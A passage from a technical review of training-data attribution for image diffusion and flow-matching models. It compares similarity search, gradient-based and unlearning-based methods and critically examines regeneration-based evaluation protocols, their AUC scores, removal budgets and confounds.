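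Similarity search did better still in *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (Briq, Fried and colleagues, August 2026). The paper studied flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction and speed with which a noisy picture should move towards a clean one. Briq, Fried and colleagues divided 28,000 celebrity faces into 12 clusters by DINOv2 similarity, retrained the model without each cluster in turn, and generated 512 faces from the same noise with every model. They defined the most influential cluster for a face as the one whose removal changed the face the most, measured in the compressed space in which the generator works.

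Before comparing methods, they checked whether this reference was stable. When they repeated the retraining with other seeds, two runs named the same cluster as the most influential only 25 per cent of the time. Chance would give 8.33 per cent. They therefore trained five models without each cluster and averaged the effects. The table shows how often each method named the most influential cluster:

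| Method | One training run | Average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random cluster | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Gradient similarity | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| CLIP similarity to the cluster centre | 27.9% | 42.9% |
| Ideal weights along the generation path | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| DINOv2 similarity to the cluster centre | 32.2% | 51.6% |

The ideal weights come from the flow-matching version of the ideal denoiser. Briq and colleagues add up each cluster's weights along the trained model's path from noise to face. This uses more information than comparing finished pictures, but it did not do better.

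DINOv2 agreed with a single training run more often than two runs agreed with each other. A low score against one run is therefore partly due to the reference run itself, and averaging the runs raised the scores of all the real methods. On average, removing a random cluster moved the faces by 0.583, removing the cluster that DINOv2 chose moved them by 0.682, and always removing the most influential cluster would have moved them by 0.718.

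The test risks being circular, because DINOv2 defined the clusters and supplied the space in which the generator worked and the researchers measured the changes. Briq and colleagues made two checks, each with one training run per cluster. With a generator that used a different compressed space, DINOv2 identified the right cluster for 34.4 per cent of 128 faces and CLIP for 28.1 per cent. With clusters defined by CLIP, DINOv2 scored 18.2 per cent and CLIP 15.2 per cent. DINOv2 led in both checks, but the second difference is small for 512 faces, and every method did much worse with the CLIP clusters. DINOv2's lead over CLIP is therefore less certain than the finding that both beat chance.

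### Why the results differ

The size of the removal explains much of the disagreement. On MS-COCO, TRAK was better than DINO search when Wang and colleagues removed 500 photographs, but worse when they removed 4,000. We would expect this if the top matches can replace one another, as with the red buses, because a larger removal leaves fewer substitutes. The same reasoning explains why the closest match meant so little in Dai and Gifford's larger training sets, while similarity to a whole cluster was a useful guide for a generator trained on 28,000 faces.

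Training set size matters for the same reason, since a larger set usually contains more substitutes. But size alone does not decide the result. Removing 4,000 photographs from MS-COCO, only 3.4 per cent of the training set, had a large effect when the photographs were chosen using DINO.

A poor result for one embedding is also weak evidence about another. The claim that similarity does not predict influence often rests on results from Zheng and colleagues, who tested pixels and CLIP but not DINO, which did much better than either on MS-COCO. But no embedding is best everywhere. DINOv2, the newer version of DINO, was slightly worse than CLIP on MS-COCO but better on faces. Captions guided the MS-COCO model but not the face generator, which may explain the difference, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

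Finally, the choice of score can reverse a comparison between methods. In Murata and colleagues' test with artistic styles, the unlearning-based method that had done so well on MS-COCO identified the most influential style only 4.7 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Yet its full ranking of the 16 styles had a correlation of 0.147 with the retrained models, higher than CLIP's 0.117. A method can order the unimportant groups slightly better and still miss the most influential one. LDS has a similar bias because it depends on the whole training set.

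The score should match the purpose. Someone who wants to remove a style from a model needs the right group at the top of the ranking, and a similarity search with a good embedding is a reasonable first attempt. A scheme that pays every contributor also depends on the rest of the ranking, where raw similarity performs poorly.

### An embedding that imitates influence

CLIP and DINO place images close together for reasons unrelated to any particular generator. In 2025, Wang and colleagues asked whether an embedding could learn to place images close together when one influences the other. They trained the embedding on attributions from an improved version of their unlearning-based method, which is accurate but takes more than two hours per generated image on MS-COCO.

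They generated 5,000 pictures and used DINO to select the 10,000 nearest training photographs for each. The teacher ranked these candidates by estimated influence, which gave 50 million examples. A small network then learned to transform existing embeddings so that the cosine similarity between a generated picture and a photograph predicts the photograph's rank. The embeddings that worked best combined DINO for the image with CLIP for the caption.

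Once the network has processed the training set, attribution is again an ordinary similarity search. Wang and colleagues tested it by retraining on the same 110 pictures as before. The last three columns give the increase in loss, in thousandths:

| Method | Time per picture | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| DINO and CLIP text, before training | 19 milliseconds | 4.88 | 5.55 | 8.02 |
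| DINO and CLIP text, after training | 19 milliseconds | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning-based teacher | 2.3 hours | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 |

Training closed half of the gap between the original embedding and the teacher for removals of 4,000 photographs. The result is close to D-TRAK's and takes a small fraction of the time, and the stored embeddings take up 354 megabytes, compared with 30 gigabytes for D-TRAK. Tuning on planted exemplars had brought almost no improvement in the same test. Both used the same search method, so the difference must come mainly from what the embeddings had learned from.

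The benefit was less clear in the regenerated pictures. When 4,000 photographs were removed, their average CLIP similarity to the originals was 0.63 with the untrained embedding and 0.61 with the trained one. When 500 were removed, the difference was smaller than the uncertainty. The teacher estimates influence on the loss, so one would expect the largest gain to appear in the loss.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding also inherits the teacher's mistakes. It learns only the order of the photographs, not how much their influence differs. The training data still depend on resemblance, because the researchers used DINO to select the candidates. Whenever they added a photograph from outside that selection, they gave it the lowest possible rank without scoring it with the teacher. Training would therefore treat an influential photograph as irrelevant if it looked nothing like the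 generated picture.

Wang and colleagues applied the same approach to Stable Diffusion, with 100,000 candidates per picture from a collection of 400 million. Retraining would have been far too expensive, so they could check only how well the embedding reproduced the teacher's rankings. The match improved with training. On MS-COCO, image embeddings had reproduced the rankings better than caption embeddings, but on Stable Diffusion, embeddings without captions did much worse than those with them. Without retraining, the test cannot show whether captions are a better guide to influence in Stable Diffusion or only to the teacher's estimates.

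## Judging attribution by regenerating the image

Most of the retraining tests so far measured influence by the model's loss on an image or its probability of generating that image. A regeneration test instead checks whether the retrained model still produces the same image from the same noise. The test uses similarity only to compare the images before and after retraining, so any kind of attribution method can choose which training images to remove.

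### Seed consistency

The test would be useless if retraining alone changed the picture. Georgiev and colleagues checked this with models trained independently on CIFAR-10, which end up with different parameters. The pixel distance between two models' pictures was far smaller when both models were given the same noise than when they were given different noise, and many of the same-noise pictures were visually indistinguishable. Their sampling procedure adds fresh noise at every step, so they had to fix that noise as well as the starting noise. The tests from 2026 use a deterministic procedure, in which the starting noise is the only source of randomness.

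Georgiev and colleagues found a weaker form of the effect in Stable Diffusion. When different released versions started from the same seed, their images resembled one another much more than images from different seeds did. This evidence is less convincing than the CIFAR-10 result because the developers made some versions by continuing to train earlier ones.

A regeneration test also requires the original and regenerated pictures to stay similar when training data is removed. The most direct evidence that they do comes from Serrà and colleagues, who generated pictures after deleting a random 40 per cent of a training set. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the SSIM between original and regenerated pictures was mostly between 0.8 and 1 after random removals.

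If the regenerated image differs clearly from the original, that is therefore a sign that the deleted images mattered. This holds only for models trained on enough data to generalise. The models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 100 faces or fewer merely reproduced their training images.

### Earlier versions of the test

In 2023, Georgiev and colleagues ran an early regeneration test, which they described as "forgetting" an image. For each of 60 images generated by a CIFAR-10 model, they removed the training images that TRAK ranked highest, retrained the model, generated again from the same seed and measured the pixel distance to the original. They did the same with the training images that CLIP and pixel similarity ranked highest. They concluded that TRAK finds images with a significant effect on the whole generation process.

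The researchers also tried a version that doesn't depend on seed consistency, in which they complete a half-finished picture many times from step 400 of 1,000. The original model performs all the remaining steps in one set of completions, while in the other, a model retrained without the selected training images replaces it between steps 400 and 300. They then compared 5,000 pictures from each set using FID, which measures how much two collections of images differ in their neural network features. They repeated this for 50 pictures each from CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO models, removing 200, 500 or 1,000 training images. At every size, removing the images TRAK selected changed the results more than removing those selected by CLIP or pixel similarity. The comparison covers the range of pictures that could have followed from the half-finished one, but it tests only a short stretch of the generation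 process.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, used regeneration to test DAS, the gradient-based method that their paper introduced. DAS estimates how much the network's noise estimates for a picture would change if a training image had been missing. For 60 generated pictures, they removed the 1,000 training images that each method ranked highest, which is a fifth of the 5,000 images in each training set. They retrained, generated again with the same seed and compared the pictures by pixel distance and CLIP similarity. CIFAR-2 contains cars and horses, and ArtBench-2 contains paintings in two styles:

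| Method | Pixel distance, CIFAR-2 | Pixel distance, ArtBench-2 | Median CLIP similarity, CIFAR-2 | Median CLIP similarity, ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 5.90 | 168.37 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| D-TRAK | 8.97 | 187.61 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| DAS | 10.58 | 203.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

Both measures rank the methods in the same order on both datasets, with DAS causing the largest change. The size of the change is harder to interpret. Pixel distances are much larger for the paintings, partly because each painting has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-2 picture, but CLIP similarity suggests that the paintings changed less. That would make sense because the painting model was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, and retraining without 1,000 paintings left intact everything Stable Diffusion had learned before fine-tuning.

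Raw distances are also hard to compare across experiments. Zhao and colleagues reported a median pixel distance of 7.68 for D-TRAK in a very similar test on CIFAR-2, well below the 8.97 in the table. Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 random images as a baseline and found that removing the images DAS selected changed the pictures more. But in their summary figures, they compare the methods only with one another, not with that baseline.

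Lin and colleagues also argue for comparing pictures instead of losses. Suppose a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. After retraining without any cats, the same seed might produce a dog, yet the loss could stay almost the same, because it measures how well the model estimates noise, not what the picture shows. To test this, they regenerated 60 pictures after removing 1,000 random training images. The pixel distance between the old and new pictures correlated at 0.257 with the change in loss and at 0.485 with the change in the network's noise estimates. The change in loss therefore accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how much the pictures changed. Since the removals were random, most of the changes were probably small, and the correlation might be higher for targeted removals.

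### The 2026 protocol

Serrà and colleagues turned regeneration into a more standardised test in May 2026, and Liu and colleagues adopted it with small changes in September. Both papers use CIFAR-10, MS-COCO and ArtBench-10, a collection of about 50,000 paintings in ten styles. The CIFAR-10 model receives no instructions, the ArtBench-10 model receives the name of a style, and the MS-COCO model receives a caption that it did not see in training. For each dataset, the protocol works as follows:

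1. Train a model on all the data and generate 20 query images, keeping a record of the starting noise.
2. For each query image, let the attribution method rank the whole training set, and take the top 2 per cent.
3. Combine the 20 lists, remove every image that appears on any of them, and retrain one model from scratch on the rest.
4. Generate the 20 pictures again from the same noise and, where there is one, the same style or caption.
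5. Compare each new picture with its original by SSIM, LPIPS, SSCD and CLIP similarity.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 20 random lists of the same length. This is the random-removal control.
7. For each metric, calculate the AUC of the method against the control.
8. Run the whole procedure six times with different starting parameters and seeds, for a total of 120 pictures.

Combining the lists saves computation because each method needs only six retrained models per dataset. Retraining separately for each picture, as Wang and colleagues did in 2024, would take 120. Serrà and colleagues estimate that one run of one method takes three to five days on a single H100 chip, including training the original model.

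Because the photographs on all 20 lists are removed together, the test is better for judging a method's lists as a group than for judging any one of them. The developer of the street model might find that the red bus has changed, but the cause could be the removal of photographs listed for one of the other 19 pictures, such as a cat or a skateboarder. The control corrects for this only in part, because it also removes images for the other 19 pictures but chooses them at random.

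Liu and colleagues use the same random seed to train the models before and after the removal, so both start from the same parameters. This is sensible because starting parameters caused most of the noise in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

### Calculating the AUC

The AUC measures how often a control picture stays closer to its original than a picture from the tested method. Suppose there are only three pictures in each group. After random removal, their similarities to the originals are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. After removal of the images that the method selected, they are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. There are nine ways to pair a control picture with a picture from the method:

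| Control picture | Higher than 0.90? | Higher than 0.80? | Higher than 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.92 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.88 | No | Yes | Yes |

The control picture has the higher similarity in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. With LPIPS, a pair counts when the control picture has the lower value.

The count of eight is also the Mann–Whitney test statistic, which is used to check whether a difference between two groups could easily have arisen by chance. If the choice of removed images made no difference, each of the 20 ways to divide the six values into two groups of three would be equally likely. Two of them give an AUC of 8/9 or higher, so the p-value is 0.10. A high AUC from three pictures per group is therefore weak evidence. With 120 pictures per group, an AUC above about 0.56 would give a p-value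 below the usual threshold of 0.05 if the pictures were independent. They are not entirely independent, because each retrained model generates 20 of them.

The AUC does not pair each picture's similarity after the method's removals with the same picture's similarity in the control. Suppose three pictures have similarities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 in the control, and 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60 after the method's removals. Every picture changed more than it did in the control, yet the AUC is only 6/9, or 0.67, because the differences between the pictures are larger than the effect of the method. Some pictures are more sensitive to retraining than others. A test that compared each picture with its own control would detect such an effect more easily.

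A high AUC doesn't imply a large change either. If every control picture had a similarity of 0.97 and every picture from the method had 0.96, the AUC would be 1, even though people might not notice the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how far the similarities fell, averaged over the four metrics. On CIFAR-10, they fell by 5.6 per cent for CLIP search, 11.9 per cent for DAS and about 16 per cent for the best methods, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for random removal. Liu and colleagues describe the pictures regenerated after removing the images their own method selected as visibly different in composition, style or content.

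### Why there are four metrics

Serrà and colleagues use four metrics so that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of any one. SSIM and LPIPS respond most to changes in layout, while CLIP similarity responds most to changes of subject. SSCD similarity falls when the new picture no longer looks like a version of the same original.

Both papers summarise the four AUCs by their average, which hides these differences. A method with an AUC of 0.70 on every metric has the same average as one that scores 0.60 on three metrics and 1.00 on the fourth. The first changes pictures moderately in all respects, while the second might consistently replace the subject but keep the layout. Someone who wants to remove a subject from a model would prefer the second. On MS-COCO, CLIP similarity does rank the methods differently from the other metrics.

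Averaging the four metrics also doesn't by itself make the result more certain. All four compare the same pairs of images, so an unlucky draw of query images affects them all.

### MUCS

Serrà and colleagues designed the protocol to test MUCS, their unlearning-based method. The name stands for mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew. MUCS makes a copy of the trained model and trains the copy to forget the query image. At the same time, it keeps training the copy on real training images, so that the copy doesn't lose its other abilities. Each step tries to reduce

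loss on a batch of training images − 0.2 × loss on the query image

The minus sign increases the loss on the query image. Earlier methods of this kind used a fixed number of steps, which can be too few for one image and too many for another. Serrà and colleagues instead measure the loss of an untrained network first, then stop when the copy's loss on the query image reaches 95 per cent of that level.

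MUCS then checks which training images the copy represents worse than the original model does. For each training image, it adds noise, measures the loss of both models and computes

skew = (loss of the copy − loss of the original) / (loss of the copy + loss of the original)

The attribution score is the average skew over 100 draws of noise. The skew divides the change in loss by the sum of the two losses, so the same change counts for more when the losses are small. If the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the skew is 0.33, but if it rises from 0.50 to 0.60, the skew is 0.09. MUCS uses the same 100 draws for both models and for every training image, since the loss depends heavily on the noise. Sharing the draws mattered more than any other design choice. The average AUC on MS-COCO fell by 19 per cent with separate draws, and by about 6 per cent when a plain subtraction replaced the skew.

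The method assumes that influence works in both directions, so if forgetting the generated bus worsens the model's performance on a photograph, that photograph helped to produce the bus. Serrà and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation. They rely on earlier experiments in which the two effects were correlated, and on their own regeneration tests.

MUCS has to repeat the forgetting and the comparison for every query image. On one H100, this takes 23 minutes per image on CIFAR-10 and 57 minutes on MS-COCO, while DAS takes 67 and 114 minutes in the same paper. CLIP search takes less than half a minute.

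### TID and TIDE

TID, the gradient-based method of Liu and colleagues, targets the network's output on noisy versions of the query image. Like influence functions, it combines gradients with the curvature of the model to estimate the effect of a missing training image without retraining:

score of image i = average over noise draws of [g(query) · G⁻¹ · g(i)]²

Here g is the gradient of the network's summed output, and G describes the curvature. For a network with 100 million parameters, G would have 10 quadrillion entries. Liu and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and approximate its part of G with two much smaller matrices, a technique called K-FAC. D-TRAK and DAS shrink the gradients by random projection instead, which introduces distortions.

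As in MUCS, the query image and the training images receive the same noise. Using different noise lowered the average AUC on CIFAR-10 by 9.2 per cent. Two correction factors in the derivation should make the estimate more exact, but they changed the AUC by only 0.3 per cent, so Liu and colleagues left them out. The derivation also keeps the gradients' original lengths, but this lowered the AUC by 6.2 per cent, so they scale the gradients to a standard length. Scaling improves the ranking but discards information about the size of each image's effect.

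TID must still compute gradients for the whole training set whenever it receives new queries. TIDE avoids this by learning to imitate TID. A small network takes the internal activity of the diffusion model as it processes a noisy image and condenses it into an embedding of 768 numbers. The network trains on batches of 128 training images. TID scores every pair in the batch, and the loss trains TIDE to rank the pairs in the same order by cosine similarity, with more weight on the top of the ranking. TIDE can then find the sources of a generated picture by looking up the nearest embeddings. On one H100, the preparation takes 4 to 10 hours per dataset, and each picture then takes milliseconds, less time than the diffusion model needs to generate it.

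TIDE learns from the generator's activity, unlike the embedding that Wang and colleagues trained in 2025. Its training pairs come from ordinary batches instead of a DINO search, so an influential image can enter the training data without looking like the query. TIDE is trained without any generated images, yet its rankings for generated images correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89.

### Results from two papers

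The table gives the average AUC over the four metrics. The number before the slash comes from Serrà and colleagues, the number after it from Liu and colleagues. DINO search uses DINOv2 embeddings in both papers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP search | 0.660 / 0.613 | 0.654 / 0.590 | 0.716 / 0.704 |
| DINO search | 0.630 / 0.631 | 0.576 / 0.567 | 0.720 / 0.731 |
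| D-TRAK | 0.702 / 0.671 | 0.748 / 0.720 | 0.713 / 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.786 / 0.762 | 0.762 / 0.804 | 0.715 / 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.897 / 0.870 | 0.843 / 0.850 | 0.757 / 0.738 |
| TID | – / 0.835 | – / 0.889 | – / 0.783 |
| TIDE | – / 0.858 | – / 0.850 | – / 0.748 |

On CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, the best methods far outperform similarity search. The gap between MUCS and either search is more than 0.2 in every case except CLIP on ArtBench-10 in the first paper, where it is 0.19. The standard errors that Liu and colleagues report are much smaller, between 0.007 and 0.035. The order among MUCS, TID and TIDE is less certain. On CIFAR-10, TIDE scored slightly higher than TID, the method it imitates, but the difference is within the uncertainty.

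The results differ on MS-COCO, where DINO search, DAS, MUCS and TIDE all score between 0.731 and 0.748 in the second paper, with standard errors of about 0.02. Only TID does better, leading DINO search by about one and a half times the combined uncertainty. DINO search, which doesn't use the generator, therefore did about as well on this dataset as most methods that do. This is consistent with the 2024 retraining test by Wang and colleagues, in which DINO search on MS-COCO achieved a large part of the best method's effect on the loss.

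The same method also scores differently in the two papers. DAS scored 0.762 on ArtBench-10 in one and 0.804 in the other, a difference of almost twice the standard error. CLIP search fell from 0.654 to 0.590, so the lead of DAS over CLIP search doubled from 0.11 to 0.21. The papers used different runs and settings, and calculated the AUC differently. Serrà and colleagues pooled all 120 pictures and compared each with all 120 control pictures, while Liu and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each run of 20 pictures and averaged the six results. A difference of 0.04 between two methods in different papers is therefore not a reason to prefer one of them, and even within one paper it may be noise.

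The second paper is also not an independent replication, since three people, including Joan Serrà, worked on both. It is somewhat reassuring, though, that MUCS scored well again, this time in a paper that was not promoting it.

A poor score can reflect the implementation as much as the method. Serrà and colleagues also tested the unlearning-based method that Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scored 0.548 on CIFAR-10, 0.510 on ArtBench-10 and 0.531 on MS-COCO, hardly better than random removal. In the 2024 tests on MS-COCO, it had raised the loss on the generated pictures more than DINO search or D-TRAK did. Serrà and colleagues wrote their own version for a different type of diffusion model and tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the method's formulation and the difficulty of tuning it may explain the low scores. The two tests also remove different numbers of images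 and measure different things, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most.

Serrà and colleagues also combined methods by adding up their rankings, giving more weight to those that had done well. Adding DINO, CLIP and caption similarity to MUCS raised the average AUC on MS-COCO from 0.757 to 0.801. The same combination lowered it from 0.897 to 0.713 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.843 to 0.813 on ArtBench-10. Without MUCS, the three kinds of similarity reached 0.755 on MS-COCO, practically the same as MUCS alone, but only 0.605 on CIFAR-10. The researchers based the weights on results from the same test, which may slightly inflate the combinations' scores. Still, the gain on MS-COCO suggests that similarity search found influential photographs that MUCS had ranked too low.

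## Where similarity misleads as a judge

A regeneration test reduces each attribution method to one average score. That score depends on the metric, on how many images each method removes, and on which other pictures use the same retrained model. Liu et al. and Serrà et al. discuss some of these weaknesses, but others show up only when their tables are compared.

### Searching and judging with the same yardstick

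On MS-COCO, the winner depends on the metric. In the table of AUCs, the number before the slash comes from Serrà and colleagues and the number after it from Liu and colleagues:

| Metric | CLIP search | DINO search | MUCS | TID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.678 / 0.648 | 0.682 / 0.683 | 0.750 / 0.722 | – / 0.773 |
| SSCD | 0.705 / 0.678 | 0.720 / 0.712 | 0.763 / 0.717 | – / 0.757 |
| LPIPS | 0.719 / 0.691 | 0.710 / 0.718 | 0.799 / 0.757 | – / 0.813 |
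| CLIP similarity | 0.764 / 0.799 | 0.766 / 0.811 | 0.715 / 0.755 | – / 0.788 |

MUCS scores better than both searches on the first three metrics but worse than both on CLIP similarity. Serrà and colleagues mention the CLIP result as the only exception among their 12 combinations of dataset and metric, but don't explain it. In the later paper, both searches are also slightly ahead of TID on CLIP similarity, but the lead is within the uncertainty.

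One explanation is circularity. CLIP search removes the photographs whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the query's. The retrained model then has few examples in that region of the embedding space, so its new picture may well fall outside the region, and CLIP similarity is the metric most sensitive to that shift. The metric could therefore give extra weight to the kind of change that CLIP search tends to cause. It can't create a change where there is none, because the search doesn't use the regenerated picture.

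The other explanation is that removing the photographs the searches find really does change the picture's subject more than its layout. If the developer removes the photographs that look most like a skateboarder, the retrained model, starting from the same noise, might keep the arrangement of light and dark but draw a different subject. CLIP similarity would then fall sharply, and SSIM much less.

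Two results favour the second explanation, though neither paper draws this conclusion. DINO search doesn't use CLIP, yet it scores at least as well as CLIP search on CLIP similarity. And when Serrà and colleagues added DINO, CLIP and caption similarity to MUCS, the AUC on MS-COCO rose on every metric, including SSIM (from 0.750 to 0.776). If similarity search had scored well only because of a quirk in the CLIP metric, the SSIM result should not have improved. A weaker form of circularity remains possible, since DINO also responds strongly to objects. Asking people whether the subject has changed would be a more independent check.

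The reversal also affects the overall comparison. In the later paper, DINO search, DAS and MUCS have almost the same average AUC on MS-COCO. Leaving CLIP similarity out of the average lowers DINO search from 0.731 to 0.704, while DAS and MUCS stay at 0.730 and 0.732. The near-tie therefore depends on one of the four metrics, although the gaps without it are still only about as large as the uncertainty.

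### Unequal removals

Twenty lists of 2 per cent each would cover 40 per cent of the training set if they had nothing in common. Random lists overlap slightly, so the control should remove 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Most attribution methods select the same images for several queries and therefore remove fewer. Liu and colleagues give the shares:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
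|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| CLIP search | 26.1% | 20.7% | 29.1% |
| DINO search | 27.5% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| D-TRAK | 31.2% | 27.8% | 29.7% |
| DAS | 27.5% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| MUCS | 30.9% | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| TID | 30.8% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| TIDE | 31.8% | 29.5% | 31.2% |

They describe the control as equally sized, but although the lists are the same length, the sets of removed images differ in size. They explain that CLIP and DINO tend to retrieve visually central images that suit many queries.

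The difference puts every method at a disadvantage against the control, and CLIP search most of all. On ArtBench-10, MUCS removed 36 per cent more paintings than CLIP search. Some of the gap between their AUCs, 0.850 and 0.590, may therefore come from how many paintings were removed rather than which ones. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

The number of images removed is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, though. On CIFAR-10, D-TRAK removed more images than DAS but had a lower AUC. On MS-COCO, MUCS removed the fewest images of any method and still did slightly better than DINO search, D-TRAK and DAS.

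Lists of equal length are also defensible. A method that lists the same painting for ten different queries may have found a painting that matters to all ten, and it would be odd to give the method extra removals for that. But the control should then remove as many distinct images as the method does, so researchers could draw a separate random control for each method. To compare methods with one another, they could instead extend each method's lists until every method removes the same number of distinct images.

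### How much to remove

The length of the lists matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues varied it for TIDE on CIFAR-10, and the average AUC rose from 0.784 with lists of 1 per cent to 0.858 with 2 per cent, 0.910 with 3 per cent and 0.938 with 5 per cent. They conclude that TIDE's good result is not specific to the standard 2 per cent, which is fair, since even with 1 per cent TIDE scored higher than DAS did with 2 per cent. But an AUC is hard to interpret without the list length, because a method could go from "good" to "excellent" just by deleting more images.

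Larger budgets also make the test less realistic. With 20 random lists of 5 per cent each, the control removes about 64 per cent of the training set, leaving little more than a third for retraining. Serrà and colleagues chose 2 per cent so that the scores would be clearly above chance while more than half of the data remained. They acknowledge that the best budget would depend on the dataset and the picture.

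Liu and colleagues also see a possible plateau above 3 per cent, which could mean that few images beyond that point have much influence. A simpler possible explanation is that an AUC can't exceed 1, so the curve has to flatten as it approaches 1, even if removing more images keeps changing the pictures. Reporting the size of the change at each budget would help distinguish these explanations.

Nobody has published such a curve for the other methods in this protocol, and there is reason to think the ranking would shift. When Wang and colleagues removed 500 photographs from MS-COCO in 2024, TRAK and CLIP search tied, with the regenerated pictures having an average CLIP similarity of 0.76 to the originals. When they removed 4,000, the average was 0.75 for TRAK but only 0.68 for CLIP search.

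### Twenty pictures, one retrained model

Pooling the 20 lists makes it hard to say why any one picture changed. On CIFAR-10, MUCS selected 1,000 images for each query and removed 15,448 in total. For each query, then, about 94 per cent of the removed images were not on its list.

Serrà and colleagues defend the pooled test by measuring the overlap between lists. The table shows the average share of images that two lists from the same method have in common:

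| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CLIP search | 5.9% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| DINO search | 6.0% | 6.1% | 3.4% |
| DAS | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| MUCS | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Unlearning-based method from 2024 | 32.0% | 39.6% | 25.9% |

They were concerned that a method might do well by always deleting the same few "hub" images on which the whole model depends. The low repetition figures for most methods count against this. The one clear exception, their own version of the method from 2024, also counts against it, because it often selects the same images but scores barely above chance. This repetition may partly explain its poor score, since it must have removed fewer distinct images than the other methods.

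But low overlap doesn't show that each list affects only its own query's picture. Two lists can share no images and still both affect the same picture of a car. In the budget experiment, lengthening the lists from 2 to 3 per cent raised the AUC, which suggests that images just below the cut-off also matter. Many of those images could be on a similar query's list. Some queries are likely to be similar, since there are 20 of them and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

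The separate retraining by Wang and colleagues is much better evidence for claims about a single picture, but their MS-COCO experiments took about 77,000 GPU hours.

A check that needs less compute would be to keep all the images on one query's list and retrain without the other images selected for the remaining 19 queries. If that query's picture changes just as much as before, its own list was not the reason. Doing this for five or ten pictures would give some idea of how serious the problem is.

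### A detectable change and a large one

The AUC and the percentage by which similarity falls can diverge, as some of the results from Liu and colleagues show:

| Dataset and method | Average AUC | Average fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MUCS | 0.870 | 16.3% |
| MS-COCO, MUCS | 0.738 | 15.4% |
| ArtBench-10, MUCS | 0.850 | 16.4% |
| ArtBench-10, TIDE | 0.850 | 13.7% |
| ArtBench-10, DAS | 0.804 | 13.7% |

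MUCS changed the pictures by about the same amount on all three datasets, but its AUC is much lower on MS-COCO. This is probably because similarities vary more from picture to picture on MS-COCO, so the results for MUCS and for random removal overlap more. An AUC of 0.74 on MS-COCO therefore doesn't show that MUCS found less influential images there than on CIFAR-10. Within a single dataset, AUC and the size of the change mostly rank the methods in the same order, but on ArtBench-10 TIDE ties with MUCS on AUC and with DAS on the size of the change.

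The percentages are also hard to compare across metrics. Liu and colleagues report that TID lowered SSCD similarity on MS-COCO by 28.8 per cent and CLIP similarity by 11.3 per cent. Two unrelated photographs usually have a low SSCD similarity but a CLIP similarity well above zero, so CLIP similarity has less room to fall. The larger SSCD drop therefore doesn't mean that the pictures changed more in the sense that SSCD measures. Averaging the four percentages gives the most weight to whichever metric has the widest range.

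In 2024, Wang and colleagues used a more intuitive unit, the number of random removals that raises the loss on a generated picture as much as a targeted removal does. To find this number, they trained models on MS-COCO with more and more random photographs missing. Removing the 500 photographs that their own method selected raised the loss as much as removing 57,500 at random, almost half of the dataset. The equivalent was 55,800 for D-TRAK and 44,300 for DINO search.

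These numbers make the effect of removing 500 well-chosen photographs easy to grasp, but they may exaggerate small differences between methods. The loss is the same after 500 random removals as after 4,000, so in that range a tiny difference in loss can correspond to thousands of photographs. The same conversion would work for SSIM or CLIP similarity, but it would require training the extra models.

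### Damage that has nothing to do with the sources

A regeneration test counts any change in the image as evidence for the attribution method, whether a red bus becomes a white van or is only blurred because the retrained model has become worse at generating all images.

The random-removal control addresses part of this problem by showing that a smaller training set alone does not explain the results. But attribution methods don't remove images at random. A method that happened to select most of the sharp photographs for removal could damage the model in general, and the control would not detect this.

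Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in 2024, in models retrained without the photographs that their method had selected for a single picture. With 40 such queries, they regenerated not only the query image but also 100 related pictures, from captions similar to the query's, and 99 pictures of other things. The table gives the average CLIP similarity to the originals:

| Photographs removed | Query images | Related pictures | Other pictures |
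|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 4,000 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The columns start from different levels, so the relevant comparison is within each column. As the researchers removed more images, the query images differed more from the originals, the related images changed a little, and the others did not change. In one example, the model no longer generated a particular bus but still generated other buses much as before. This is good evidence that the removals were specific, at least for that method and when the researchers removed images for one query at a time.

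Neither of the two pooled tests from 2026 includes such a check, although they remove far more of the training set. Zhang and colleagues, who study how influence develops during generation, use a comparison that would suit them. They removed all paintings of one style from a training set with two styles, ukiyo-e and post-impressionism, and used random removal of the same size as a control. They then calculated whether the model's error had grown more for the removed style than for the remaining one. Applied to regenerated pictures, the calculation would be

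specific change = (S_random − S_method for the query images) − (S_random − S_method for bystanders)

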